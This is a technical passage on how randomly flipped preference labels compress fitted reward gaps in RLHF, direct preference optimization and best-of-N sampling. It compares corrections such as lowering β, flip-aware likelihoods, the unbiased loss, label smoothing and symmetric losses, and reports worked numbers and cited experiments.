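Adding a constant to every reward therefore has no effect, but shrinking the gaps does.

### Shrinkage acts like a larger β

If label flips divided every reward gap by the same number T, the exponent would become reward/(Tβ). Training would then produce the same policy as the true rewards with a penalty of Tβ, called the effective β. When 10 percent of labels flip and all the gaps are small, T is 1.25, so the policy stays as close to the reference as if the developer had set β 25 percent too high.

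Lowering β from 1 to 0.8 cancels this shrinkage. A developer who tunes β by judging the resulting responses would make this adjustment without knowing that any labels had flipped.

Retuning β also works for large reward gaps if the fitted rewards are a fixed multiple of the true ones, as they are for linear rewards with elliptically distributed features. With a flip rate of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2 for the true gaps, the fitted weights are 0.64 times the true weights, so setting β to 0.64 gives the same policy as the true rewards at β = 1.

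### Large gaps that retuning cannot restore

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model has learned their apparent gap L. The trained policy then picks the better one with probability σ(L/β). At β = 1 this equals the recorded preference probability q, so the policy gives the worse response as often as the labels mark it as better.

| True gap Δ | No flips, β = 1 | 10% flips, β = 1 | 10% flips, β = 0.8 | 10% flips, β = 0.51 |
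|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 62% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 93% | 98% |

Setting β to 0.8 corrects the smallest gap but not the others. Setting it to 0.51 corrects the gap of 4, but makes the policy favor the better response too strongly in the closer pairs.

The ceiling does the most harm when good responses are rare. Suppose the reference policy writes a good summary 1 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the true reward gap between them is 8. At β = 1, training on the true rewards would raise the share of good summaries to 97 percent. If 10 percent of the labels are flipped, the apparent gap shrinks to 2.19. Training then multiplies the odds of a good summary by about 9, which raises the share to only 8 percent.

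How much this matters in practice depends on β. Nishimori and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their language model experiments. At that value, true reward gaps of only 0.2 and 0.4 are enough to give the better response probabilities of 88 and 98 percent. Flips shrink such small gaps by nearly the same factor, so lowering β to 0.08 restores both probabilities almost exactly. The ceiling still exists, but it allows the odds to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. It would limit the policy only if the reference policy made the better response extremely unlikely, which can happen when responses are long.

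A single β cannot correct for different flip rates across topics. If 5 percent of labels flip for cooking questions and 30 percent for tax questions, a β of 0.4 roughly corrects small reward gaps on tax questions. But at a true gap of 1 between two cooking answers, it makes the policy choose the better one 90 percent of the time instead of the correct 73 percent. Lowering β also magnifies errors in the fitted rewards, including any that favor longer responses.

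### The same ceiling in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, treats

β · log(policy(response)/reference(response))

as the response's implicit reward, and minimises the ordinary log loss on differences in this quantity. With plenty of labels for one pair, the implicit reward gap therefore approaches L. It has the same ceiling of log((1 − ε)/ε), and the trained policy has the same probabilities as in the table.

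A few flipped labels can hold the gap down because of how the gradient weights them. Each label pushes the policy towards the recorded winner, with a strength proportional to the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards assign to the opposite label. At an implicit reward gap of 2.20, a label that contradicts the implicit ranking pushes nine times as hard as one that agrees with it. If judges are unanimous and 10 percent of labels flip, agreeing labels are nine times as common, so the opposing pushes cancel at that gap.

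### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If label flips shrink the gaps between rewards but don't change the ranking, it returns the same response from those N as it would without the flips.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the resulting distribution. When repeated responses are rare, best-of-N returns a response with probability

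N · reference(response) · (share of reference responses it beats)^(N − 1).

This formula depends only on the responses' ranks. With N = 4, the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability is 5.8 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the median, whatever the rewards are. The same distribution also solves the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(N − 1) for a different reward, which is essentially the logarithm of the share of reference responses that a response beats.

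Sessa and colleagues train a policy to imitate the best-of-N distribution, which avoids drawing N samples for every answer. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also trains a policy towards it, and notes that ignoring reward sizes helps because reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards. The compression that label flips cause would not affect such a policy, but the ranking reversals that can occur when a model fits many pairs would. Errors in the estimated ranks also matter more as N grows, because the share of answers that a given answer beats is raised to a higher power.

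Gap sizes matter again in soft best-of-N, which picks a sample at random with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. If two samples have a true reward gap of 4 and 10 percent of labels are flipped, ordinary best-of-two still always returns the better sample, while the soft version with weights of exp(reward) returns it 89 percent of the time. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, soft best-of-N produces the same distribution as the KL-penalised objective. Aouad and colleagues used exponential weights to check whether their results on dataset size depended on ordinary best-of-N.

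Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to be right up to an increasing transformation, since its purpose is to identify good responses. This is true for best-of-N, but a policy proportional to exp(reward/β) also depends on the sizes of the reward differences. Nishimori and colleagues prove a weaker result for that policy: if the fitted rewards rank all responses correctly, its average true reward is higher than the reference policy's, because training raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. The improvement can be tiny, though, because the fitted rewards can rank all responses correctly but differ so little that the policy barely changes.

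### Inverting the formula when the flip rate is known

A developer who knows the flip rate, which comparisons alone rarely reveal, can recover the true gap of a single pair as log[(q − ε)/(1 − q − ε)], where q = σ(L). Small gaps grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Near the ceiling, the result is very sensitive to errors in the apparent gap and the assumed flip rate. At a flip rate of 10 percent, an apparent gap of 2.05 gives a true gap of 4, but an estimate that is 0.1 too high gives 5.1, and one that is 0.1 too low gives 3.4. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 8 percent instead, the apparent gap of 2.05 gives 3.2. At 12 percent, the formula has no solution because 2.05 is above the ceiling for that rate.

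Correcting for label noise by inverting the fitted gaps is less reliable when the reward model was fitted to many pairs, because each gap is a compromise between them. If judges compare each pair among A, B and C equally often, and the true gaps are 2, 2 and 4, the fitted gaps are 1.21, 1.21 and 2.43. Inverting 1.21 gives about 1.65 instead of 2, and 2.43 has no inverse. The noise should therefore be corrected before or during the fit.

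### Putting the flips into the likelihood

Let z be the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The flip-aware loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

If the Bradley–Terry model and the flip rate are correct, the true rewards now reproduce every recorded probability, so the fitted reward gaps are additive and have no upper limit. Xu and colleagues prove a similar consistency result for the case where each pair has its own flip rate.

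This loss is convex only while the fitted reward gaps are small (below 1.10 at a 10 percent flip rate). It levels off when a label contradicts a large gap, which limits the effect of flipped labels but can also keep training from correcting a bad fit. If the model wrongly puts the worse response ahead by 8, each correct label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.003, compared with nearly 1 under the ordinary loss. Starting from rewards near zero makes this less likely. Neural network training is non-convex anyway, so losing convexity here matters mainly for linear rewards.

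Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that the flip-aware loss is biased, because its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean labels. This doesn't bias the fitted rewards in large samples, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted label probability equals q, which happens at the true gap.

### The unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss whose average over the flips does equal the clean loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, had worked out a general version for classification, with performance guarantees, after Stempfel and Ralaivola proposed one in 2009 for a single loss function, the hinge loss. If ℓ(z) is the ordinary loss, the corrected one is

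[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

A label is unchanged with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, and a flip changes the sign of z. When we average over these two cases, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1.

For the log loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The correction consists of a linear bonus for widening the reward gap in the direction of the label. Adding a linear term to a convex function leaves it convex, so the corrected loss avoids the non-convexity of the flip-aware likelihood. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the bonus is 0.125 per unit of gap.

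On a single pair, inversion, the flip-aware likelihood and the unbiased loss all give the same answer whenever a finite one exists, but they can differ across many pairs. If judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the unbiased loss still converges to whatever an ordinary fit to clean labels would give, while the flip-aware likelihood may not. If the model is correct, the flip-aware likelihood gives more precise estimates on a large dataset because it gives less weight to labels that are probably flips.

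Nothing limits the bonus, so a model that can fit each label separately can keep widening every gap and lower the loss without limit. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which generalises the correction to more than two classes, notes that the corrected loss can fall below zero. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that flexible models such as deep networks overfit when this happens. The correction also adds noise. For a pair with a fitted gap of 4 and a 10 percent flip rate, random flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of 1.5 per label.

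Reweighting the labels can achieve a similar correction. If the true gap is 4 and 10 percent of labels are flipped, labels for the better response must count about seven times as much as labels for the worse one for the ordinary loss to reach its minimum at the true gap. But these weights depend on the gap the developer is trying to estimate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the current policy's implicit reward gap as a guide, though after ordinary training that gap is closer to L than to Δ. When the flip rate is unknown, *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct during training.

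### Label smoothing shrinks the gaps again

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. At a smoothing rate u, the loss is

(1 − u)ℓ(z) + uℓ(−z),

which is the average loss if a further share u of the labels had flipped. Some developers set u to the suspected flip rate, but this repeats the distortion instead of removing it. Flips multiply the margin of preference by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it again by 1 − 2u. Small gaps shrink by about the same two factors.

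When ε and u are both 10 percent, the estimated reward gap is about 64 percent of the true gap if the true gap is small. True gaps of 2 and 4 are estimated as 1.07 and 1.44, and the upper limit on the estimated gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. In the example with two equally likely responses and β = 1, the policy then picks the better response 74 percent of the time when the true gap is 2 and 81 percent when it is 4.

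The unbiased loss is label smoothing with a negative rate, u = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so 1 − 2u = 1/(1 − 2ε). *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows this for classification with symmetric noise. Positive smoothing can still be useful when there is only one label per pair, because it stops the model from widening the reward gaps without limit.

### Experiments with the corrections

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive endings for film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40 percent of the training labels and gave the correction methods the true flip rate. The table shows the average true reward of the model's reviews. Without flips, the average was 0.99 for both kinds of training.

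| Loss | Direct preference optimization | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Smoothing hurt in one case and helped in the other. The unbiased loss did best in both, but the task doesn't show whether it recovered the sizes of the reward gaps. The researchers kept only pairs whose true rewards clearly differed, and always labelled the one with the higher reward as better before flipping, so a policy could hardly be too confident. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the largest reward gap the ordinary loss fits is 0.41, and a lower β might have achieved some of the unbiased loss's gain.

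Tests by Nishimori and colleagues are less favourable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model directly on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, and a language model judged its responses against reference responses. On UltraFeedback with 40 percent added flips, the win rate was 55.5 percent with the ordinary loss, 54.4 percent with smoothing and 55.2 percent with the unbiased loss, even though the unbiased loss used the true rate of added flips. On the other dataset, the three win rates were within 0.1 points of each other.

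One possible reason is that the three losses have gradients in the same direction while the implicit gaps are small. At a 40 percent flip rate, the unbiased loss's gradient is initially five times as large as the ordinary loss's, and the smoothed loss's is a fifth as large. Many optimisers largely cancel such constant factors, and other differences may have little time to develop in a single pass over the data.

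### What symmetric losses recover

In the same test, the sigmoid loss reached 60.7 percent. Without added flips, it also scored higher than the ordinary loss, at 63.3 percent against 60.3, so only part of its advantage comes from resistance to the added noise.

Symmetric losses such as the sigmoid can be used without knowing the flip rate, and they can preserve the order of the responses but not the sizes of the gaps. For a pair with a true gap of 0.5, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, just as it does for a pair with a gap of 4. The fitted sizes therefore depend on when training stops and how strongly the developer regularises the model. At β = 1, a policy should pick the better of two equally likely responses 62 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5. With the sigmoid loss and no regularisation, that share would approach 100 percent because the loss exaggerates the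 gap, whereas flips shrink it.

These losses also have an optimisation problem. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, point out that every non-negative symmetric loss is non-convex. This is because the only convex functions for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant are straight lines, and a sloping line must fall below zero somewhere. A reward model trained with a symmetric loss is best suited to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards.
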